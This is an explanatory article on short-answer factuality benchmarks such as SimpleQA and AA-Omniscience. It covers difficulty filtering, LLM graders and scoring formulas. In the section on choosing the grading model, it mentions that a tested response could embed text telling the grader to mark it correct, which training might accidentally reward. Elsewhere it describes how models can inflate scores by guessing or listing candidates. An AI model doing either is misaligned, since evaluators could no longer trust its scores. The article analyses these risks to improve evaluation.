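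Filtering also clearly biased the rankings against the model used as the filter. Nearly every model fell several places when the researchers filtered the data with the same pretrained model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues found signs of the same problem in ANLI, a dataset that people wrote while trying to fool a particular model. This method is closer than filtering to how OpenAI's trainers worked. In two of ANLI's three rounds that model was RoBERTa-Large, and it scored markedly below chance on the resulting questions. The researchers had too few datasets of this kind to draw strong conclusions.

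These were small models that the researchers trained for each task, and AFLite often removed more than half the data, so the effect may differ in size on SimpleQA, though it probably runs in the same direction. Questions stay in the benchmark partly because a model got them wrong, and closely related models are likely to share some of those mistakes because they learned from similar text.

On this evidence, GPT-4 models are the most likely to be at a disadvantage on SimpleQA. SimpleQA Verified spreads the disadvantage across models from three companies, but does not affect other companies' models in this way. FACTS Parametric avoids the problem for the proprietary models on its leaderboard, but it would be a poor way to compare them with the five open-weight models used to filter its questions, which score close to zero by design.

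### How filters concentrate label errors

Difficulty filters tend to keep questions with incorrect reference answers, because the grader marks even correct responses to them as wrong.

Keeping only the questions a model misses can increase the share that have wrong reference answers. Suppose a team writes 1,000 questions, and 30 of them (3%) have wrong reference answers. The model answers 60% of the other 970 correctly and misses 388. It is also marked wrong on all 30 mislabelled questions, because its answers don't match the reference answers. The team keeps 418 questions, of which 7.2% are mislabelled.

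Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives the general formula:

θ = πc / f

Here π is the share of items that are mislabelled before filtering, c is the share of those mislabelled items that survive the filter, f is the share of all items that survive, and θ is the share of surviving items that are mislabelled. In the example, θ is 0.03 × 1 / 0.418, or 7.2%.

The problem grows as the filter model improves. A model that answered 90% of the sound questions correctly would miss only 97 of them, and the same 30 errors would make up about 24% of the filtered set. But c can be less than 1. A model may repeat a false answer it learned from the same web page the annotator used, or, when a question has several defensible answers, may happen to give the one in the key. If the model in the first example matched 10 of the 30 faulty answers, the mislabelled share would rise only to 4.9%.

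This calculation shows what could happen if someone filtered SimpleQA's questions again without rechecking them. It does not mean that 7% of SimpleQA is mislabelled, because OpenAI estimated the benchmark's 3% error rate after filtering.

Guo measured the effect on photographs instead of questions. He used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Two teams have relabelled its 50,000 validation images by hand, so he could count the wrong labels that remained after each filter. The relabelling he treats as primary showed that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one common classifier got wrong, 28% were mislabelled. He then kept only the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong, and 61% of those with a settled annotation were mislabelled. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, the hard cases that a difficulty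 filter is meant to find.

The evidence for text is less direct. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, a 2026 analysis of a widely used multiple-choice test, estimates that questions flagged for faulty answer keys are much harder for models than the rest. A difficulty filter would therefore tend to keep the flagged questions.

According to the University of Sydney (2026), the builders of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, rejected any question that a leading AI model could answer. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. The faults included wrong answers, ambiguous wording and missing information. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from the same exam and found 16 with an incorrect or physically impossible reference answer.

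Neither review compares the exam with the questions its builders rejected, so neither shows how many of these faults the filter caused. Expert questions are also easy to write incorrectly, even without a filter. But the faults clearly lowered scores. The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong.

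### Why filtering is still worthwhile

Without a filter, leading models would start with scores near the maximum on a short-answer test. If they already answered 95% of the questions correctly and the answer key was wrong for another 3%, only about two points would be left for improvement. Most of the questions also wouldn't help rank the models, because every model would answer them correctly.

The 30 faulty questions in the example above are in the set with or without the filter. The filter increases their share by removing sound questions. Easy benchmarks have the same problem once models get good enough. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports that in several older benchmarks, including the school mathematics set GSM8K, the percentage of mislabelled or badly written questions is higher than the error rates reported for frontier models.

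Filtering is therefore reasonable for comparing models, provided that the builders limit the distortions it introduces. Phang and colleagues suggest combining a diverse set of filter models to make the comparison fairer, but warn that this would not stop filtering from favouring examples on which human annotators disagree. Using several models can even make label errors more common among the remaining questions. If every model in a large group has to fail, few sound questions survive, but all the models can be marked wrong on a question whose reference answer is false.

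Benchmark builders can correct label errors by checking the answers after filtering, which also takes less work because fewer questions remain. The filter results can help locate errors, since a question that many strong models fail is more likely to have a wrong reference answer. In Guo's tests, the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong contained about as many label errors as the images flagged by a standard method for finding them.

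A label check done after filtering has to be thorough. ImageNet-Hard's builders removed 2,280 filtered images with debatable labels, but by the newer relabelling, 32% of its images from ImageNet still had no correct label among the accepted answers. ImageNet-A had a lower error rate. People selected clear pictures of single objects after the filter had run, and one annotator, checking blind, found errors in 10% of them, no higher than ImageNet's own rate. The human selection may not be the only reason, because the filter also let the classifier choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories, which concentrates errors less.

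The rule can also depend on which models fail. For a question set intended for a search-equipped model, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping a question if a strong model solved it at least 12.5 percentage points more often than a weak one, or if the weak model never solved it. When the weak model does better, the reference answer is often plausible but wrong. The second condition would let through a wrong reference answer that neither model matched, so the developers used a separate check in which a model read the question with its reference answer and judged whether the answer was valid.

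FACTS Parametric was the most exposed to wrong reference answers passing its difficulty filter, but it also had the most extensive human check. A false provisional answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably have passed, since the filter kept a question if none of the five open-weight models gave the same answer. Three annotators then reviewed every remaining question. SimpleQA's second trainers also worked after the filter was applied. Haas and colleagues reconciled their sources after most of their difficulty selection, and cutting 73 more questions afterward could have raised the share of any remaining errors by only about a fourteenth. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether people reviewed AA-Omniscience's questions before or after the difficulty tests.

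## How a model grades the answers

Grading compares each model's responses with the reference answers. Researchers used to do this with software that matched strings of text, but SimpleQA and its successors use a language model as the grader because of string matching's failures.

### What string matching gets wrong

The strictest method is exact match, which gives credit only if the response is identical to a reference answer. Programs usually strip punctuation and common words first, but "Professor Michio Sugeno" still fails if the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno".

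A looser method, token F1, gives partial credit for shared words. If the reference answer has r words, the response has c words, and they have s words in common, the score is:

F1 = 2s / (r + c)

If the reference answer is "Michio Sugeno", the answer "Professor Michio Sugeno" has a word-overlap F1 score of 0.8. The full sentence "The winner of the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 was Michio Sugeno" scores 0.27, or 0.4 without the common words. "Michio Suzuki", a different person, scores 0.5, so any pass mark low enough to accept the correct sentence also accepts the wrong name.

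Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, measured how often these methods go wrong. They collected about 23,000 human judgments on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset in which systems find their answers in a Wikipedia passage. The raters decided whether a system's answer conveyed at least as much as the reference answer without adding anything misleading. They accepted 55% of the pairs in which the system's answer did not exactly match the reference.

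Token F1 scored some correct answers too low and some wrong answers too high. For a question about whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806, "Napoleon" scored 0 against the reference answer "Napoleon's", and for another question, "0.5–1.4 m" scored 0 against "50–140 cm", which is the same range. But "P is not equal to NP" scored 0.84 against "NP is not equal to co-NP", although these are different claims about computational complexity.

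Whether two answers are equivalent can also depend on the question, which neither method takes into account. "Secondary school" is as good as "secondary school teachers" if the question asks what types of teachers are retiring. Bulian and colleagues found that token F1 came closer to human judgment when it had more reference answers to compare with. But writing them is expensive, and the list of acceptable answers may never be complete.

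String matching probably does even worse on closed-book tests, where a model chooses its own words instead of copying them from a passage. Roberts and colleagues reread the Natural Questions answers from T5 that exact match had marked wrong, and found that more than a third were not wrong.

Bulian and colleagues trained BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether two answers were equivalent. Its judgments matched the raters' more closely than token F1 scores did.

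### SimpleQA's grading prompt

By 2024, general-purpose models could do this comparison without special training. Wei and colleagues gave a ChatGPT model a long prompt with instructions and examples, followed by the question, the reference answer and the response. The model replied with one letter for one of the three grades.

A correct response fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. An incorrect response contradicts the reference answer, even if it hedges. A response that neither fully gives the reference answer nor contradicts it counts as not attempted.

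Wei and colleagues illustrate the grades with the question of which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina in the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst.

| Response | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Wout Weghorst scored at 83' and 90+11' in that game" | Correct | The extra detail does not contradict the reference answer |
| "Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect | It names a different player |
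| "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst" | Incorrect | It adds a second scorer |
| "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" | Incorrect | Hedging does not excuse the second name |
| A suggestion that the user look it up online | Not attempted | It gives no answer |

Most of the prompt's examples concern the names of Barack Obama's children. The grader should accept both "sasha and malia obama" and a longer response that gives their full names and birth dates. It should mark "Malia" alone as incorrect, but mark a response as not attempted if it names Malia and admits uncertainty about the other child, presumably because giving only her name implies that the answer is complete.

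Other rules keep the grader from rejecting answers over minor differences. It should accept "San Francisco" when the reference answer is "San Francisco, California" and the question asks only for a city. If the reference answer gives both the number and the title of a television episode, either is enough. The grader should also overlook misspelled names, such as "Hyoong Won Choong" for "Hyung Won Chung". This is reasonable when the person is clearly the same, but the grader has no sources to check whether an unfamiliar spelling belongs to someone else.

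The grading prompt requires numbers to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference answer. If the reference answer for a paper's citation count is "120k", 124k and 115k are correct because both round to 120k, while 113k is incorrect. The same prompt contradicts this rule by accepting "1.75" for a height of 1.73 metres.

The number rule is also lenient with vague answers, so adding one word can change a grade from incorrect to not attempted. In the citation example, "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted, on the grounds that it neither confirms nor contradicts the reference answer.

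### How OpenAI checked the grader

Wei and colleagues read 300 responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on two. They concluded that the grader works "pretty well" in practice but acknowledged they had not formally studied its performance.

Two disagreements in 300 is a low rate, but the sample is small, so the true rate for a similar mix of responses could plausibly be from 0.1% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues don't report which models wrote the responses or which grades the disagreements involved. If both were among the 100 marked correct, the error rate for that grade could be as high as 7%.

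The audit of the answer key gives a second estimate of the grader's error rate. The grader wrongly rejected 15 of the third trainer's correct answers, or about 1.6%. But those answers came from people who knew the rules, while language models often add background, caveats and corrections, which give the grader more to interpret.

### The responses that confuse it

Haas and colleagues looked for responses that were hard to grade. They collected answers to SimpleQA Verified's questions from several models and had SimpleQA's grader mark each answer ten times at a temperature of 2.0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and 2.0 is very high. If the grader only slightly favours one grade, it will sometimes return another. The researchers then read the responses that received the most conflicting grades and found four recurring patterns:

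- Some responses were correct but included extra information or corrected the question. One correctly named Sri Prakasa as governor of Assam from February to May 1949, but added that his term ran until May 1950.
- Others gave a number that was only approximately right. The reference answer for how many stars the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify per hour by 1913 was 200, and a model answered three per minute, or 180 per hour.
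- Some claimed that the information did not exist or was hard to find. Asked for the full name of a Colombian footballer called Juan Guzmán, a model replied that it could not find him in major databases.
- Others avoided the question without plainly refusing. Asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't explicitly say, though he had clearly been there a long time. The reference answer was 7.

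The grader was inconsistent about whether the answer was correct in the first two cases, and about whether the model had attempted the question in the last two.

The test was a good way to find weak points, but it doesn't measure the error rate. Haas and colleagues do not report how often the ten grades conflicted, and they would conflict less often at an ordinary temperature. The grader could also give the same wrong grade all ten times, which the test would not detect.

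### A range for each number

The Annie Jump Cannon question shows why SimpleQA's number rule is hard to apply. The reference answer, "200", could have one significant figure or three. An answer of 180 is correct if the reference has one, because 180 rounds to 200, but wrong if it has three.

Haas and colleagues replaced the general rule with an acceptable range for each number. They sorted 201 numeric answers by how much precision seemed reasonable:

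| Type of answer | Allowed error | Number of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small counts and inherently exact quantities | None | 89 |
| Medium-sized quantities, generally 51 to 10,000 | About 1% | 84 |
| Very large quantities, generally over 10,000 | About 5% | 12 |
| Codes, identifiers and data errors | No range set | 16 |

One question is how many UN Volunteers served around the world in 2019. The reference answer is 8,282, and the new range of accepted answers is 8,199 to 8,365. The grade for one model's answer, 8,333, therefore changed from incorrect to correct.

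The ranges make grading more consistent, but they can allow less precise answers than the question asks for. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578. A model that missed by 46 visitors now passes, but so would one that answered 2,050,000, because the range starts at 2,006,000.

Grading rules like these can affect scores as much as real differences between models. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score by 1.9 points on the same 1,073 questions, equivalent to about 20 more correct answers. On the finished benchmark, the F-scores of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 differ by only 0.4 points.

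### Responses that list several answers

SimpleQA's grading prompt includes, among its examples of incorrect answers, a response that offers three possible pairs of names for Obama's children, one of which is right. Haas and colleagues moved almost the same response to the examples of "not attempted".

Their new rule allows a response to mention several candidates as long as it eventually commits to one, which the grader then judges. If the response never commits, it counts as not attempted. The researchers wanted to prevent models from raising their scores by listing several guesses in case one was right.

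A model that lists several candidate answers earns no credit under either SimpleQA's rule or SimpleQA Verified's, but only SimpleQA's rule counts the list as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 50 incorrectly, and lists several candidates for the other 10. Its accuracy is 40% under both rules, but its accuracy when attempted is 40% under SimpleQA's (40 of 100) and 44.4% under SimpleQA Verified's (40 of 90). A score that subtracts points for wrong answers would also be higher under SimpleQA Verified's rule.

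One reasonable argument for the new rule is that when a model offers three possibilities and states that it can't choose, the user can tell not to rely on any of them, much as when a model abstains. But the rule applies even if all three candidates are wrong. A model that always named two people instead of one would never receive an "incorrect" or a "correct".

Haas and colleagues also told the grader to consider only the part of a response that directly answers the question, and to ignore anything else unless it contradicts the reference answer. That should help with responses like the one about Sri Prakasa. Haas and colleagues did not measure how often the original and revised graders agreed with people, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

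### When "not attempted" becomes too broad

Ko, Chae and colleagues (2025) wrote 938 questions about Korean culture for *KoSimpleQA* and used GPT-4o to grade the responses. They found that the grader too often treated failures as abstentions, and they identified three kinds of response it had marked "not attempted" that they thought should be "incorrect".

The first was a false refusal, in which a model gives a made-up reason for not answering. One question asked who was the first non-Italian to win the International Puccini Award (the soprano Sumi Jo), and a model answered that there were no clear records. The second was an irrelevant answer. One question asked for the courtesy name of a Joseon-era painter, and the response instead named the wrong painter and described him as talented. The third was gibberish, such as a response about a pianist that turned into broken words in several languages.

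SimpleQA defines "not attempted" as any response that lacks the full reference answer but does not contradict it, which helps explain these grades. Gibberish meets both conditions because text with no clear meaning cannot contradict anything.

Ko and colleagues narrowed the "not attempted" category to responses in which the model plainly admits that it doesn't know or can't answer, and offers no guess or explanation. They then reviewed the outputs of one model, Naver's HCX SEED 14B in its reasoning mode. The grader's agreement with human experts on whether a response was incorrect or not attempted rose from 75.27% to 97.58%.

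This is the clearest measured improvement to any of these graders, but it comes from a single model's outputs. If other models produce fewer false refusals and less gibberish, the original prompt would have graded their answers more accurately. The 75.27% figure covers only one distinction, so it does not mean that a quarter of all grades were wrong.

KoSimpleQA's rule conflicts with that of SimpleQA Verified, which added examples of evasive responses so that its grader would consistently treat them as not attempted. Under KoSimpleQA's rule, the response about *Severance* would probably be graded incorrect, because it makes a false claim about what the show reveals. The stricter grade seems fairer to users, since someone told that a fact was never recorded may be more likely to stop looking for it than someone told "I don't know."

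The KoSimpleQA prompt also contradicts itself. Ko and colleagues kept SimpleQA Verified's example of a list of candidate answers, which the grader should mark as not attempted. They added an instruction to mark as incorrect any response that expresses uncertainty but still speculates. A list of candidates fits both descriptions, so its grade may depend on which instruction the grader follows.

### A fourth grade for imprecise answers

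Jackson and colleagues added a "partially correct" grade to AA-Omniscience for answers that are accurate and nearly complete but have the wrong level of detail. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A partially correct answer leaves the score unchanged, so the model is not penalized as it would be for making something up.

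The new grade gives the grader another distinction to make, and the prompt's examples are inconsistent about it. If the reference answer is 100 million, the grader should mark 100.2 million as correct because it matches to the last significant figure. But if the reference answer is 28, it should mark 28.1 million as only partially correct because it gives more detail than required, even though 100.2 million also does. Another example marks NumPy version "1.5" as incorrect because it is incomplete when the reference answer is "1.5.0". This is stricter than the treatment of "25", but Jackson and colleagues require identifiers such as version numbers to match exactly.

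These benchmarks make grading easier by telling the tested model to reply with only the answer. This leaves less extra text that could cause grading errors, but it also makes the responses less like those people normally receive.

By this point, the four benchmarks treat some identical responses quite differently:

| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified | KoSimpleQA | AA-Omniscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
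| Lists several candidates without choosing | Incorrect | Not attempted | Conflicting instructions | Not attempted, if the model admits it doesn't know |
| Falsely claims that no record exists | No specific rule | Not attempted | Incorrect | No specific rule |
| Rounds a number too much | Incorrect | Depends on the range | Depends on the range | Partially correct |

### Choosing the grading model

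The same prompt can produce different grades with different models. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues compared four candidates with manual grading and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview because its grades agreed best with the manual ones. The other three were GPT-5, a larger and generally more capable model, and two open-weight models. The researchers don't report the agreement rates, so readers can't tell whether the choice mattered much.

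They also found that a model's overall score barely changed across ten runs of the benchmark. This justifies running it only once, but it doesn't validate the grader, which could make the same mistakes in every run.

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience, again citing strong agreement with human judgment. Most models' scores on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points. The company changed the graders of two other benchmarks and updated a third at the same time, so AA-Omniscience scores could have moved by more than the index, or hardly at all.

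SimpleQA results provide a little evidence that a model's total score can stay the same when the grader changes. Wei and colleagues reported an F-score of 38.4% for GPT-4o. Haas and colleagues later evaluated GPT-4o on the same questions with GPT-4.1 as the grader, and their figures also imply an F-score of 38.4%. This comparison covers only one model, and two graders can produce the same total while disagreeing about individual responses.

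A grader might also favour responses from its own model family. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reports minimal bias of this kind in a panel of three models that grades legal documents. The risk should be smaller still for short answers, because the grader compares them with a fixed reference and relies little on its own preferences.

A response could also include text aimed at the grader, such as an instruction to mark the answer correct. For the legal benchmark, Artificial Analysis tells its graders to ignore such text. The prompts for SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified, KoSimpleQA and AA-Omniscience contain no similar warning. None of their papers describes a model doing this, but a developer who trained a model using one of these graders could accidentally reward the behaviour.

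### How grading errors change a score

The effect of a grader's mistakes depends on how accurate the tested model is. Let a be the model's true accuracy. Let f be the false-negative rate, or the share of correct responses that the grader fails to mark correct. Let g be the false-positive rate, or the share of all other responses that it wrongly marks correct. The accuracy that the benchmark reports is:

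observed accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)g

The first term counts the correct responses that the grader accepts, and the second counts the other responses that it accepts by mistake. Suppose f is 2% and g is 1%, which is plausible given OpenAI's limited checks:

| True accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Other responses accepted | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 0.95% | 5.85% |
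| 40% | 39.2% | 0.6% | 39.8% |
| 95% | 93.1% | 0.05% | 93.15% |
| 100% | 98% | 0% | 98% |

At 40% accuracy, the grader's false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out. At 95%, the grader has few wrong answers to accept by mistake, so its false negatives lower the score by almost two points, and more than a quarter of the model's apparent failures are grading errors. A grader that was adequate when GPT-4o scored 38.2% can therefore become a problem as models improve.

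If f and g were the same for every model, the errors would not change the ranking. They would only shrink the gaps slightly, so that a true difference of 5 points would appear as 4.85, and researchers could calculate the true score from the observed one. But certain styles of response confuse graders, and some models use those styles more than others. If one model habitually adds caveats, for example, the grader might wrongly reject 4% of its correct answers but only 1% of another model's. If both models had a true accuracy of 95%, they would then score 91.3% and 94.1%.

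Builders can reduce false negatives by combining a model with simple software. Artificial Analysis uses a numeric check alongside the grader on AA-AnalystAgent, another of its benchmarks, which has short-answer questions about spreadsheets. A response that equals the reference value in the right units and at the required precision passes, even if the grader marks it wrong. Because the check can never fail a response, it avoids the excessive strictness of exact match but cannot correct false positives.

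### How much depends on the questions

In OpenAI's audit, the answer key caused more errors than the grader. If the audit's error rates held for language models and the grader never accepted a wrong answer, a model that gave a factually correct answer to every question would score about 95.6%, losing 2.8 points to faulty questions and 1.6 to grader errors.

Precise questions also make grading easier. One that asks "which city" spares the grader from deciding whether a law firm is an acceptable answer. Even people find such decisions difficult when the questions are looser. Two of Bulian and colleagues' raters agreed on whether answers were equivalent 92% of the time, although this figure excludes exact matches, the easiest cases. Haas and colleagues also left the grader less to decide by writing ranges for approximate numbers into the answer key. Careful questions and reference answers probably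 matter more than the choice of grading model for telling correct answers from the rest.

Writing questions carefully can't settle whether a response is incorrect or not attempted, because that depends on how a model expresses doubt. The grading prompt matters most for this distinction, which has the largest effect on the scores of models that frequently abstain. Claude 3 Haiku answered 5.1% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and abstained on 75.3%. If a stricter grader marked one in ten of those abstentions incorrect, the model's accuracy on attempted questions would fall from 20.6% to 15.8%. The same change would hardly affect GPT-4o, which almost never abstained.

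## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions

Grading gives each model three totals: correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. On SimpleQA Verified's 1,000 questions, Haas and colleagues' results work out at about 398 correct answers, 595 wrong answers and 7 abstentions for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had 192 correct answers, 163 wrong answers and 645 abstentions. GPT-4.1 got twice as many questions right but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Which model did better depends on how large the penalty for a wrong answer should be, and the common scoring formulas set very different penalties.

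### Accuracy and the F-score

Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect answers and n the number of questions left unanswered. Two simple measures follow:

accuracy = c / (c + i + n)

accuracy when attempted = c / (c + i)

GPT-4.1's accuracy is 39.8%, and its accuracy when attempted is 40.1%. For Claude Opus 4, the figures are 19.2% and 54.1%.

Either measure is easy to exploit when used alone. Accuracy treats an abstention like a wrong answer, so guessing never lowers a model's score. Accuracy when attempted ignores abstentions, so a model could score 100% by answering only the question it is surest of and skipping the rest.

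Wei and colleagues therefore combined the two in an F-score, their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

A wrong answer adds 2 to the F-score's denominator and an abstention adds 1, so a model that replaces a wrong answer with "I don't know" raises its F-score, unless it has no correct answers and the score stays at zero. If a model attempts every question, its F-score equals its accuracy. A model can score about 30% by answering every question and getting 30% right, or by answering about 24% of the questions and getting 80% of those right, which is 19% of all questions.

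The original SimpleQA results contain a small misprint. Wei and colleagues list GPT-4o's accuracy as 38.2% and its accuracy when attempted as 38.0%, but by definition the second figure can't be lower than the first. Their totals give an accuracy when attempted of 38.6%.

On SimpleQA Verified, GPT-4.1's F-score is 39.9% and Claude Opus 4's is 28.3%, so GPT-4.1 is well ahead by this measure.

### When guessing raises the F-score

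Wei and colleagues point out a weakness in the F-score, an observation they credit to Adam Kalai, a researcher at OpenAI. They prove that a model raises its expected F-score by guessing whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Guessing also raises the expected score when that chance is much lower.

Suppose a model has already answered some questions and must decide whether to attempt one more. Write D for 2c + 2i + n. If it abstains, n grows by 1 and its F-score becomes 2c / (D + 1). If it guesses, the denominator becomes D + 2 whether the guess is right or wrong, and the numerator rises by 2 only if the guess is right. With a chance q of being right, the expected F-score after guessing is (2c + 2q) / (D + 2). Guessing is better when:

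(2c + 2q) / (D + 2) > 2c / (D + 1)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves:

q > c / (2c + 2i + n + 1)

With thousands of questions, the extra 1 hardly matters, so the right-hand side is about half the model's F-score. GPT-4o's F-score on SimpleQA was 38.4%, so it would gain from any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right. The threshold reaches 50% only for a model with a perfect score, which is why Wei and colleagues' proof holds for every model.

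Guessing can raise a model's F-score even when most of the guesses are wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of SimpleQA questions correctly and abstained on 35.0%, which gave it an F-score of 35.0%. If it had guessed on every question it skipped and been right a quarter of the time, its accuracy on attempted questions would have fallen from 44.5% to 37.7%, but its F-score would have risen to 37.7%. Guessing would have lowered its F-score only if fewer than 17.5% of the guesses were right.

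The threshold also depends on how the model did on all the other questions and, oddly, is lowest for the models that score worst. Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, would gain from guesses with a 5% chance of being right, while a model with an F-score of 80% should abstain unless its chance is above 40%.

### Subtracting points for wrong answers

Wei and colleagues suggest a penalised score as a way to avoid this problem. Each correct answer earns 1 point, each abstention 0 and each wrong answer −p, and the score is the average. If a model's chance of being right is q, a guess is worth q − p(1 − q) on average. This is above zero when:

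q > p / (1 + p)

The threshold is the same for every model and question, and whoever sets the penalty can choose it.

| Scoring rule | Guess if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| Accuracy (p = 0) | 0% |
| F-score, for a model with F = 38.4% | 19% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 33% |
| Penalty of 1 | 50% |
| Penalty of 3 | 75% |
| Penalty of 9 | 90% |

By the same formula, the F-score's threshold near GPT-4o's level is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.24 points for each extra wrong answer. A model could therefore give four wrong answers for each additional correct one and still raise its score slightly.

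The table shows the penalised score, multiplied by 100, for four of Haas and colleagues' results. A penalty of 1 reverses the order of GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6% | +11.7 | −75.5 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3% | +7.2 | −80.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8% | 59.5% | 0.7% | 39.9% | −19.7 | −138.7 |
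| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3% | +2.9 | −29.7 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 would tie if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 0.48. Someone should therefore prefer Claude to GPT-4.1 only if they think a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. At a penalty of 3, Claude would also overtake Gemini 2.5 Pro. All 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested would then score below zero, which is worse than a program that replied "I don't know" to every question.

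This comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because nobody told either model that wrong answers would lose points. GPT-4.1 might have abstained more often if it had been told. Wei and colleagues also concede that any value of p is somewhat arbitrary.

Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the prompt itself state the scoring rule, telling the model to answer only if it is more than t confident because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. In the penalised score, setting p = t/(1 − t) makes the threshold p/(1 + p) equal to t. A threshold of 50% therefore gives a penalty of 1, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. (Their paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but the formula gives 3.) If the prompt states the threshold, one model can in principle score best at every setting by adjusting how often it abstains. Otherwise, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a model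 that answers more readily will score best under others.

### The argument that accuracy encourages hallucination

The proposal comes from a broader theory of why models confidently state falsehoods. The theory begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Spelling rules appear so often in that text that models learn them almost perfectly. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can only know it from having seen it. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should be expected to give false birthdays at least about 20% of the time. The proof builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much remains unseen. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match those of the text it learned from. Short-answer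 benchmarks select obscure facts, so they test models where this theory predicts the most errors.

Later training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks discourage this. When only accuracy counts, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the other gave partial credit. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that new hallucination tests will help much unless the main benchmarks also change. Exams provide a precedent for penalizing wrong answers. The American SAT used to deduct marks for them, and several Indian entrance exams still do or have done so in the past.

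In a blog post accompanying the paper, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the argument with the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models. The last two rows below follow from their figures.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| F-score | 29.7% | 24.1% |
| Score at p = 1 | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini is two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. gpt-5-thinking-mini still has the higher F-score, even though that measure has a low threshold. The example is therefore a good argument against reporting SimpleQA accuracy alone, but the F-score, SimpleQA's own summary measure, already ranks these two models sensibly. Kalai's group later acknowledged that people often use accuracy as the headline figure for SimpleQA, although its creators did not intend this.

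### Testing the incentive

The peer-reviewed version of the theory, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment on whether different scores would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucination. In this method, a model answers each SimpleQA question twice, then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first one, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers tried this with four frontier models, without mentioning any scoring rule in the question.

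| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score at p = 1 | Score at p = 1 with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 43 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 5 | 28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 2 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 7 | 14 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model and raised every model's penalised score. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 10 correct and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. A developer judged on accuracy would reject the method. The F-score, calculated from these rounded figures, rises by about three points for GPT-5, falls by about two for Grok 4 and stays almost the same for the other two, so it is not a clear guide to whether to use the check.

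The researchers then stated the scoring rule in each question, as partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. This gives the same thresholds and is easier to understand. If "I don't know" earns 75% credit, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. With the rule stated, the method helped all four models at every penalty tested, including zero.

When the penalty for errors is zero, a model should never abstain, so the researchers had it choose the better of its two answers instead. Accuracy rose by one or two points because each model got a second try, so the gain has little to do with abstaining.

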